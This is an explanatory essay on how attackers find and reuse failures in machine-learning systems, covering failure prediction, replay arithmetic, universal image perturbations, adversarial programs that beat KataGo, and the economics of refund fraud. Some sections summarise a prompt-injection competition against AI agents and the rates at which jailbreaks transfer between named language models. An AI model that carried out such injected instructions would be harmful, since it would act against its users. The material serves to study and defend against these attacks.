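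Attackers who lack an exact copy of the target model can search on a similar model and hope that the attacks they find also work on the target. How well this works depends on how alike the models are. Uesato, O'Donoghue and their co-authors found that attacks built on a similar model barely reduced one defended model's accuracy, but when they searched the defended model itself, they could make it fail on every image. When borrowed attacks fail, the reason can therefore be that the two models make different mistakes, rather than that the target makes few.

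### Learning to predict failures

When failures are very rare and a test shows only whether the system failed, an attacker may have no score to guide the search. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by training a second model to predict where the system would fail.

Researchers tested two systems in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a human-like body that had to stay on its feet from a random standing position. The final version of the second system typically fell about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to provide examples for a predictor. Its training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs, and a tester who picked starting positions at random would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

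Earlier versions of the systems had failed much more often, and the developers had records of those failures. The researchers trained the predictor on these records, assuming that situations that were hard for a weak version would still be comparatively hard for the final one. They then used it to rate a large batch of random starting situations, which took almost no compute, and ran the system only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this until the system failed.

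| | Driving | Human-like body |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Range over five versions of the system | 65 to 250 times | 2,100 to 3,800 times |

The time saving was smaller because the predictor takes time to train. Finding a fall took 77 hours on average with random testing and six minutes with the predictor. Including 70 minutes of training, the predictor was 61 times faster. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

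Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replaying the starting positions that had caused falls during training. This typically took about 10,000 runs to find a fall. For one of the five versions, none of the old positions caused a fall, although the system still failed from other positions. The predictor did better because it could pick out new situations that resembled the old ones.

All the situations in these tests came from the same random source as the ordinary ones. The researchers searched faster than chance only by choosing which normal inputs to test. A fraudster who can guess which ordinary applications a bank's system is likely to get wrong has a similar advantage.

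These speed-ups are for developers, who have the training records and can run the system as often as they like. An outside attacker will usually do worse. They would need to learn from a weaker relative of the system, such as an older version, whose failures resemble the target's. If the final system fails in entirely new ways, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places.

The predictor can also help developers choose what to release. In one test, the researchers compared 50 versions of the system that controlled the human-like body. After 500,000 runs of random testing, 36 versions had never fallen, so the researchers could not rank them. The predictor quickly found failures in the weaker versions, which helped the researchers choose one that was more than three times as reliable.

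### Search by many self-interested users

People can end up searching for a system's errors even if nobody sets out to attack it. If many people each choose whether to accept the system's decision, and each has information the system lacks, mistakes in their favour will be overrepresented among the decisions they accept.

Suppose a company uses an algorithm to make offers on houses. Its estimates are right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. If owners know exactly what their houses are worth and accept any offer above that, they will turn down the half of offers that are too low. The company will buy only when it has offered too much, and it will overpay by about 4% on average, or $16,000 on a $400,000 house. A test on all houses would show no bias, because it would include the ones that owners refused to sell.

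Offering 5% less than its estimate wouldn't fix the company's problem. Only about 16% of owners would then accept, all of them people whose houses the algorithm had overvalued by more than 5%. The company would still overpay by about $10,500 on average. More accurate estimates would help, since the loss per house shrinks in proportion to the errors. Real owners don't know exactly what their houses are worth, and some will take a low offer to sell quickly, so a business like this can make money.

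Limits on tries per account are useless in this example because no owner needs more than one. The owners' tries together make up the search, and each owner is guided by what they know about their own house, such as a damp cellar that isn't in any database.

Some commentators see this mechanism in the losses of Zillow, an American property website that bought houses using automatic price estimates, renovated them lightly and resold them. Zillow overpaid for many of the houses, lost about $420 million and laid off a large part of its staff. In their view, the estimates were good on average, but homeowners and estate agents with better information sold Zillow the houses it had overvalued.

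Zillow is a plausible but unproven example of this kind of search, because its loss alone doesn't show that owners selectively accepted offers that were too high. A company that buys houses to resell months later also has to forecast the market. If prices rise less than it expects, it can lose money on every house, including those whose owners knew nothing special. When Zillow closed the business in 2021, it blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Both explanations could be true, since owners are keener to sell when offers are too high across the board. Separating them would require comparing the company's errors on houses it bought with its errors on houses whose owners declined its offers and later sold to others. If the errors were about the same in both groups, selection by sellers would explain little of the loss.

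### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

Developers often test a defence by running a list of known attacks against it and reporting how many inputs it still gets right. Since an attack can miss errors, the result depends on how well the listed attacks search for them.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and their co-authors used stronger searches to retest five published defences for image models, keeping the same limit on how far the attacker could change each pixel.

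| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the image before classifying it | 75% | under 10% |
| Removing the attacker's changes with a denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 36% | under 1% |
| Transforming the image in ways that block gradients | 15% | 0% |
| Training the model on attacked images | 47% | no meaningful drop |

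Four of the five defences ended up below 10% accuracy. They had made errors harder for the searches in the original tests to find, for example by making the gradient useless, but had not removed most of them. Only the defence that trained the model on attacked images held up, at 47%, though a better search might lower that figure.

Researchers can sometimes tell that a defence is weaker than reported without building a better attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defence should never do better against a stronger attacker, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. If a paper reports higher accuracy against white-box attackers, who have the whole model, than against attackers who see only its answers, the white-box search probably went wrong. Another check is to add random noise to the images. Ford and colleagues did this with several defences that other researchers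 had already broken, and found that none of them improved the model's accuracy on noisy images.

Summaries of test results can hide failures too. Testers often run several attacks, calculate the model's error rate under each and report the highest. Goodfellow shows that this can be badly misleading. Suppose a test has two images and two attacks, and each attack fools the model on a different image. The reported worst-case error rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both attacks on each image succeeds every time. With 100 images and 100 attacks that each work on a different image, the reported figure would be 1% and the true figure 100%.

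His remedy, attack bundling, counts an image as a failure if any attack on the list works on it. This gives a more accurate figure, and a developer who has already run the attacks can calculate it from the existing results. Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks before committing to one, which someone with a single chance and no copy of the model to practise on can't do. If the model's answers are partly random, an attack that worked once may fail the next time, so the tester has to run each attack repeatedly and compare averages.

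Bundling makes better use of a list of attacks but doesn't add to it. Real attackers can study a new defence and design an attack around it, or combine old attacks in ways the list doesn't include, as Zhang and colleagues did to get past the chatbot defence SAGE.

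## How one failure is repeated, varied and carried to other systems

Once an attacker has found an input that makes an AI system fail, reusing it takes very little effort because the search is already done. The simplest method is replay, which means sending the same input again. If exact copies stop working or don't suit the attacker's purpose, the attacker can keep the part that causes the failure and change the rest. The input may also work on other systems that the attacker never searched.

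### Sending the same input again

In the test set attack, the attacker sends ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong, then keeps sending that one. If the attacker can send m inputs in all, nobody notices the repetition, and the system always gives the same answer to the same input, the average number of errors depends only on m and the system's ordinary error rate, r.

The system gets input number j wrong if the attacker has found a mistake by that point. The chance that the first j inputs would all have been right is (1 − r)^j, so the chance of a wrong answer at input j is 1 − (1 − r)^j. Averaging this over all m inputs gives:

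expected error rate under attack = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (r × m)

A CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 2% would get about 200 of 10,000 ordinary inputs wrong. If an attacker sends the 10,000 inputs and repeats the first one that fails, the classifier gets 9,951 wrong on average, or 99.51%. Goodfellow's shorter calculation gives about the same result. Finding the first mistake takes 50 tries on average, and the attacker repeats it for the remaining 9,950. His general formula is (m − 1/r)/m, where m is the number of inputs and r is the error rate.

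The short formula works well when the search takes up a small part of the attack. It becomes inaccurate when 1/r is close to m, because it assumes every attacker needs the average number of tries to find a mistake. An attacker who would have needed 30,000 tries but has only 10,000 counts as minus 20,000 mistakes, which cancels out the gains of luckier attackers. With 10,000 tries and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives an attacked error rate of zero. In fact, 63% of attackers would find a mistake within those tries, and some would find it early enough to repeat it thousands of times.

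| Ordinary error rate (r) | Error rate under attack, full formula | Error rate under attack, short formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8% | below zero |

The full formula and its results are a recalculation that doesn't come from Goodfellow's paper, and they change one of his conclusions. He writes that the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 to keep its error rate under attack down to 5%. By the full formula, it would need about 1 in 97,000. This strengthens his argument, since he already doubted that many tasks allow an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Some inputs are too ambiguous for any classifier to get right reliably.

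When r × m is well below 1, the full formula is close to r × m / 2, because the attacker has a chance of about r × m of finding any mistake and, on average, half of the inputs are left when they find one. Repetition therefore multiplies a very low error rate by about 5,000 over 10,000 inputs. The multiplier grows with the length of the attack, so a system with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 has an attacked rate of 4.8% over 10,000 inputs and 90% over a million.

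These averages combine very unequal outcomes. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, about 90% of attackers with 10,000 tries would find nothing, while the rest would cause errors on about half of their inputs. If 50 such attackers worked separately, there would be a 99% chance that at least one found an error, which they could then share with the others.

An attacker who has first searched a private copy of the system can send the live one only inputs already known to cause errors. Gilmer and colleagues point out that defences which lower accuracy on ordinary inputs also make the test set attack easier. If a defence raises the ordinary error rate from 2% to 4%, the attacker needs an average of 25 tries to find an error instead of 50.

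All of this depends on nobody reacting to thousands of identical inputs. Goodfellow proposes changing the system while it is in use, for example by having it refuse inputs it has already received.

### When the system's answers vary

Some systems pick their answers partly at random, as chatbots normally do, so the first mistake an attacker sees may be a fluke. If a model answers every input wrongly 2% of the time, repeating an input that failed once will produce another failure only 2% of the time. A second model might always fail on 2% of inputs and never fail on the others. A tester who runs each input once can't tell the two models apart, because both have the same ordinary error rate, but an attacker who repeats a failed input can raise the second model's error rate to nearly 100%.

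An attacker facing a randomised system has to estimate how often each input fails. This needn't take many queries. If the attacker resends a failed input ten times, the chance of at least five failures is less than one in a million for an input with a 2% failure rate, but more than 99% for one with an 80% failure rate.

The attacker also has to decide when to stop searching. Someone with 1,000 tries left and an input that works 60% of the time can expect 600 successes. Searching for an input that works 90% of the time raises that number only if the search takes fewer than about 330 tries, ignoring any successes during the search.

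Randomness gives little protection on inputs that the model usually gets wrong. Goodfellow shows that if the right answer to an input isn't the model's most likely answer, the model gets that input wrong more than half the time. Some wrong answer is then more likely than the right one, and since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the right answer's must be below 0.5. If an attacker keeps repeating the input that fails most often, their success rate approaches that input's failure rate over a long attack. Randomness helps much more when the model gets every input right most of the time, because repeating an input then never pushes the error rate above one half.

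*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 language models. The models acted as agents that could use tools, edit code or operate a computer. Participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make it do something harmful without telling its user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

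The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed on the same model where they had first succeeded. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns worked. Some failures are expected, because an attack that works one time in ten still enters the collection if it succeeds once.

### Asking for one particular mistake

The figures for the test set attack count any wrong answer as a success. An attacker who needs a specific wrong answer has fewer errors to use. Goodfellow's rough adjustment is to divide the error rate r by k, the number of possible answers. CIFAR-10 has ten, so an error rate of 2% becomes 0.2%, and the average search grows from 50 tries to 500. Over 10,000 inputs, the attacker gets the chosen answer about 95% of the time, compared with 99.5% when any wrong answer counts. With 1,000 possible answers and the same 2% error rate, the attacker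 gets the chosen answer only about 9% of the time.

A speech recogniser can output an enormous number of different sentences, so ordinary recordings would almost never produce the one an attacker wants. Guided search can do better because it moves towards that sentence. Randomness in a model also protects more against specific errors than against errors in general. If a randomised model has ten possible answers, the attacker's preferred wrong answer can be the most likely one and still come up little more than 10% of the time.

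Dividing by k assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. But an image model is more likely to misclassify a cat as a dog than as a lorry, so the difficulty depends on which mistake the attacker needs.

Many security systems can only accept or reject. The only mistake such a system can make on a fraudulent payment is to accept it, which is what the fraudster wants, so needing a specific error adds no difficulty. The relevant value of r is therefore the share of fraudulent payments the system accepts, rather than its overall error rate.

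### Keeping a pattern and changing the rest

Exact replay suits an attacker who doesn't care which input gets through. A pirate who wants to stream one boxing match tonight and a different one next week needs an attack that also works on new material. So does an attacker whose target blocks exact copies of known attacks.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that image classifiers can have reusable weaknesses. They studied six well-known neural networks that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. For each network, they calculated one pattern that changed its answer when they added the pattern to almost any photograph. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people could barely see it.

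To build a pattern, the researchers ran a program that went through 10,000 images one at a time. If the current pattern already changed the network's answer to an image, the program moved on. Otherwise it calculated the smallest extra change that would alter the answer, added this to the pattern and trimmed the result to stay within the limit. It went through the images repeatedly until the pattern fooled enough of them. The calculation used the network's internal values, so the attacker needed white-box access.

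The researchers then added each pattern to 50,000 photographs that they had not used to build it. The patterns changed the networks' answers on between 78% and 94% of them. A pattern built from only 500 images, too few to include one from each of the 1,000 categories, still fooled one network, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of new photographs.

Most of the effort goes into building the pattern. After that, the attacker just adds it to each new photograph, without any queries, whereas the searches in earlier sections had to start over for every image. If the pattern works on 78% of photographs, an attacker who can swap one photograph for another needs to try about 1.3 on average to get one wrong answer.

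These rates count any change of answer, so they overstate what an attacker with a particular aim could do. The patterns pushed most photographs into a few categories, and someone who wanted a different category would need a different pattern. But blocking one pattern would not be enough, because putting the images in a different order produced clearly different patterns that also worked. The researchers also trained one network further on images with ten such patterns mixed in. A new pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of photographs, down from 93.7%.

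Attackers can also reuse the same text with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the successful attacks from their competition by similarity of wording. The largest group contained 63 slightly different attacks, all written by one participant. Between them, they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 tasks. Because the researchers grouped only successful attacks, the result doesn't show how often the template failed.

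### Carrying an exploit to another system

An exploit transfers when it is found on one system and also works on another. Transfer is most certain when the second system is a copy of the first. If a vendor sells the same fraud detector to many companies, an input that fools one company's installation will fool every other installation with the same version and settings. Attackers can also spread their search across customers, so that no company sees many failures unless the vendor combines their records. Exploits are somewhat less likely to transfer between customers who set their own thresholds or run different versions. Shared software also helps defenders, since one correction by the vendor can protect every customer.

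Exploits can also transfer between systems that different people have built. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each network's pattern on the other five.

| Network used to build the pattern | Answers changed on the same network | Answers changed on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
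| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |

Every pattern was weaker on other networks but still changed at least 39% of answers. The pattern that was strongest on its own network did not transfer best, and VGG-19's pattern, the weakest on its own network, changed more than half of the answers on every other one. Patterns transferred especially well between closely related networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. An attacker who doesn't know which network a service uses could therefore try a pattern from a public one, with a fair chance of success on the first attempt. The chance can be much smaller against a defended model, as the Uesato team's retests showed.

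### How researchers beat superhuman Go programs

The most detailed record of one exploit's reuse comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

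KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also has a search procedure that explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Researchers trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo, assuming that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its internal values. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the new program played only against a fixed version of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

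The new program began with random play and would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they increased how much search KataGo could use. They could do this because KataGo's developers had published its whole training history.

The first opponent trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this opponent got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the opponent more points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented early passes, and the opponent lost every game.

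The researchers repeated the procedure against the corrected KataGo, and the new opponent found a different weakness. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture. Training this opponent took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows this opponent's results against KataGo without the extra rule.

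| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The opponent plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server, it ranked as a beginner. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. KataGo had been available since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before. Years of ordinary use by strong players may miss a failure that a directed search can find.

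Wang and colleagues then tested the opponent, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low compared with its record against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The opponent was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' moves, and those predictions were often wrong.

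Transfer was uneven even between versions of KataGo. Training had fitted the opponent that exploited early passes closely to the latest version. By the end of that training, it beat the latest version almost every time, but it beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training in only about 22% of games.

A person carried the exploit to other systems more successfully than the program did. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the opponent's games and learned the ring strategy well enough to use it without a computer's help. On the online server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each. Other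 people have since used the strategy against several Go programs, including ELF OpenGo.

The trained opponent's moves and predictions suited KataGo, while the human player understood the idea and could adapt it to each program. Finding the idea had taken thousands of GPU days, but he could reuse it without any computing power, access to the target's network or many practice games against it.

The researchers caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo's developer has since retrained it on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained opponents using ring attacks still won more than half their games against later versions.

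### How often attacks transfer between language models

Recent measurements of how well attacks transfer between language models vary widely. In the largest comparison, Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 of its models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. During the competition, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of those against Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded, so for both models, an attack that had already worked on some model was about five times as likely to succeed as a typical attempt. The reruns included attacks that had originally beaten the same model, which raises the rerun success rates somewhat.

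How well attacks transferred also depended on which model they had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, since an attack strong enough to beat a hard target will often beat an easy one. The researchers also warn that participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on others, which may inflate the transfer rates.

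*JailBound* (2026) measures how well jailbreaks developed on one openly available model, Qwen2.5-14B, work on other models without adjustment.

| Target | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 43.9% |

The closed commercial models did better than the small open ones, but none came close to stopping every attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, reports a similar ceiling in its own tests, with the attack that transferred best succeeding about 43% of the time on average. Several attacks there worked better on the new target than on the model they came from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a model trained to write attacks against one target could also attack leading models it had not trained on, including one from the GPT-6 family.

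*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), however, concludes that jailbreaks don't transfer reliably from open models to proprietary ones. This is compatible with the figures from *JailBound*, since an attack that works a fifth of the time is unreliable but still useful to someone who can try several attacks.

The similarity between two models helps predict whether a jailbreak that works on one will transfer to the other. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers all 380 pairings of 20 openly available models and finds no pair of very similar models with weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so using an unusual model isn't dependable protection.

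The instructions given to a model can also affect whether an attack transfers. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks that people had written against other models. When the test prompts included two simple warnings against following hidden instructions, 7% of the attacks succeeded. Either warning alone kept the rate near 7%, but removing both raised it to 25%. Two companies that use the same model can therefore face quite different risks from the same attack, depending on how they have set it up.

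## When an exploit pays, and what error rate would deter it

An attacker who is after money will search for an exploit only if it is likely to earn more than the search costs. That depends on the cost c of each try, the probability p that a try succeeds, the money V that each successful use brings in, and the exploit lifetime K. K is the number of successful uses the attacker can expect before someone notices the exploit and closes it.

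The first success takes 1/p tries on average, so the average search costs c/p. The exploit then earns K × V. Searching pays when:

K × V > c/p

An operator who wants to deter searching needs a success chance low enough to reverse the inequality:

p < c/(K × V)

Suppose a shop uses an automatic checker to decide refund claims. The checker approves one false claim in 10,000, each refund is $50, and each attempt costs the cheat 2 cents. Careless cheats, who make up claims and learn nothing from the results, together send 20,000 false claims a year. They spend $400 and get about two refunds, worth about $100.

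Another cheat keeps varying a false claim until the checker approves one, which takes about 10,000 tries and costs $200. The cheat then sends the same kind of claim 1,000 times before the shop notices, and takes $50,000. The checker has approved about 9% of this cheat's claims, although it would still approve 0.01% of ordinary false claims in a test.

To deter this search, the shop would need a checker that wrongly approves fewer than one false claim in 2.5 million (2 cents divided by $50,000). For someone who can use a successful claim only once (K = 1), the threshold is one in 2,500. The checker's error rate is a quarter of that second threshold, low enough to deter one-off cheating, but it is 250 times too high to deter searching. The stricter threshold is hard to confirm by testing. By the rule for tests without failures, the shop would have to run about 7.5 million false claims through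 the checker with no wrong approvals.

Even a checker that meets the threshold will attract some attackers, because they don't know its error rate. A cheat who has failed 30,000 times has spent $600 and learned only that p is probably below one in 10,000, so further attempts could still be well worth making. If p is exactly one in 2.5 million, a gang that spends $1,000 has a 2% chance of finding an exploit and would break even on average. If 50 gangs each spend that much, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds an exploit.

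### How each quantity moves the threshold

The table changes one part of the refund example at a time and leaves the checker's error rate at one in 10,000.

| Change to the example | Average cost of the search | Takings before closure | Error rate that would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $50,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| A try costs 0.2 cents | $20 | $50,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| A try costs $1 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
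| A refund is $5 | $200 | $5,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| The exploit also works at nine other shops | $200 | $500,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| The shop closes the exploit after 10 uses | $200 | $500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| The shop closes the exploit after three uses | $200 | $150 | 1 in 7,500 |

Only the last change makes the search unprofitable with the existing checker. A shop that reliably noticed the exploit within three refunds would gain nothing more from a better checker, at least against this attacker.

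The value of p depends on the attacker as well as the checker. If an attacker can use the checker's answers to find an exploit in 100 tries instead of 10,000, the search costs $2. If the attacker keeps that hundredfold advantage no matter how accurate the checker becomes, the ordinary error rate would have to fall to one in 250 million to deter the attack.

K is the number of times an attacker can collect, which may be far lower than the number of times the system would fail. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives stolen bank passwords as an example. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that nobody can reverse. A thief can use each mule only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. Even a thief with thousands of working passwords can therefore profit from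 only as many as the supply of mules allows. If our refund cheat needs a new bank card for every two refunds, 1,000 refunds require 500 cards.

Rival attackers also affect K. Ransbotham and Mitra studied attacks on 333 ordinary software flaws in 2006 and 2007 in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*. When a flaw was made public immediately, attacks spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more companies, but the number of attempts was about 3.6% lower. They see a race in which publicity helps attackers but also makes security firms work faster. An exploit that many people know about may therefore earn each of them less.

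An attacker who already has a working exploit gains little from a second until someone blocks the first. Allodi and Massacci include this in a model of attackers who face a large fixed cost to develop each exploit. The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer simple flaws and be slow to exploit new ones. The researchers report that a large set of observed attacks fits these predictions. A system could therefore have hundreds of failures that attackers don't use because they need only one.

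### Bans and arrest as part of the price

The 2 cents in the example covers only the cheat's time and computing. If the shop closes an account after five rejected claims and a new account costs $1, each try costs another 20 cents. The search then costs $2,200, still a small fraction of $50,000. Closing accounts also does nothing once the search has succeeded, because the shop then approves the claims.

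A small risk of prosecution changes the result much more. Suppose each rejected claim carries a one in 10,000 chance of a prosecution that the cheat would pay $50,000 to avoid. That adds $5 to the cost of each try and brings the cost of the search to just over $50,000, which is enough to deter the cheat even if the checker doesn't improve.

Goodfellow's two examples, the guarded door and the fake-image detector, are at opposite ends of this scale. At the door, where each failure risks arrest, an intruder who keeps coming back with different trick glasses may be even more likely to be caught. Suppose one pair in 20 works and each failure carries a one in ten chance of arrest. About two times out of three, the intruder would be arrested before getting in, even though the system's 5% error rate is 500 times that of the refund checker.

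The propagandist who uploads fakes risks almost nothing by failing. If the detector misses one fake in 100, finding one that passes takes about 100 uploads and, at 2 cents each, costs $2. Here K can be 1, since a single fake can reach millions of people. If that fake is worth $10,000 to the propagandist, the detector would have to miss fewer than one in 500,000 to deter the search. An intruder who buys a copy of the door system can also search without risking arrest, but the price of the copy is a fixed cost to add to c/p.

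### The argument that most attacks don't pay

This analysis assumes an attacker who has chosen a target and knows how to turn success into money. Critics of worst-case thinking say that such attackers are much rarer than the research on attacks implies. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) cite estimates that fewer than 5% of users have their accounts hijacked in a year. If security is only as strong as its weakest link, people who reuse passwords and ignore warnings should be victims constantly.

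They answer that someone who attacks the public at large has to make a profit on average. A dog's name will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Suppose the name opens one account in 1,000 and each opened account yields $100. Each name is then worth 10 cents on average, so an attacker who spends $1 of labour on each one loses 90 cents a time, even though 1,000 of the million people would be profitable victims.

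Herley's general condition for a profitable attack is that the average gain, counting failures, must exceed the full cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. If only one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. Without such a feature, even a technically easy attack can lose money.

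Laboratory attacks often ignore how hard it would be to get the access and knowledge they require. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that flags hospital staff who look at patient records without good reason. The attack assumed that a doctor or nurse had the detection model and knew many of the record requests across the hospital. Even 30% of one week's requests is about 24,700, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only 140 that week. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

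Evidence from practice supports this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) concludes that actual attackers use simple tactics. In a talk on the work, Apruzzese said the team had searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection software, but it relies on the earlier work and offers no new evidence. It adds that simple changes made without any queries are more practical.

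These findings are better evidence of how attackers search than of whether they do. The refund cheat, like anyone who resends an input that worked, needs patience but no gradients. Attackers' success by such simple means suggests that c is low, which should worry an operator. Evasion also happens in practice. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues (including Apruzzese), reports that analyses of real phishing pages confirm that machine-learning detectors are prone to it. Incident databases probably contain few quiet frauds, since a victim may never learn how the attacker found the weakness.

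### Easier ways to do the same harm

Attackers also compare an exploit with other ways to achieve their aim. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which a vandal can simply knock over. A subtly altered sign takes effort and expertise to make, and it may not work on the car that drives past.

The comparison helps the operator decide where to spend money, but it doesn't make the operator safe. A car that can't cope with a missing stop sign is dangerous whether or not anyone attacks its image classifier, so Gilmer and colleagues want designers to build cars that handle missing signs. For our shop, the equivalent might be a dishonest employee who approves false refunds for a share of the money. If that is easy to arrange, a better checker won't save much. But someone else could still spend $200 to find the exploit, and the shop could lose money both ways.

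Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, develop the argument into advice for companies. They compare an ordinary model with a hardened one that is slightly less accurate on normal inputs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, hardening is worthwhile when:

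loss of accuracy < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

If the original model is 95% accurate and one input in 100 is an attack, a hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the hardened model's accuracy could be as low as about 86%. Training a hardened model can also take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. The three authors advise most companies against hardening, partly because cheaper measures outside the model often work as well, and partly because attackers have simpler options. For example, someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis would find it easier to edit the patient's record than to alter the scan undetected.

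This model treats the share of attacks as a fixed number that the company can look up. In the refund example, the share depends on whether anyone has found an exploit. Before the search begins, the shop's records show only careless cheating, and a manager who put that figure into the formula would decide to do nothing. By the time the records show a serious attack, much of the $50,000 is gone. The assumption about hardened models is also optimistic, because an attacker who finds one failing input in a hardened model can repeat it as easily as in any other model.

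Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their advice for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and suppliers whose models run inside their customers' products. One of their cases is a $77 million fraud against a Chinese tax office that used face recognition. They also expect the advice to become outdated, because as a company fixes its ordinary security problems, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest attack left.

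### Which systems the objection covers

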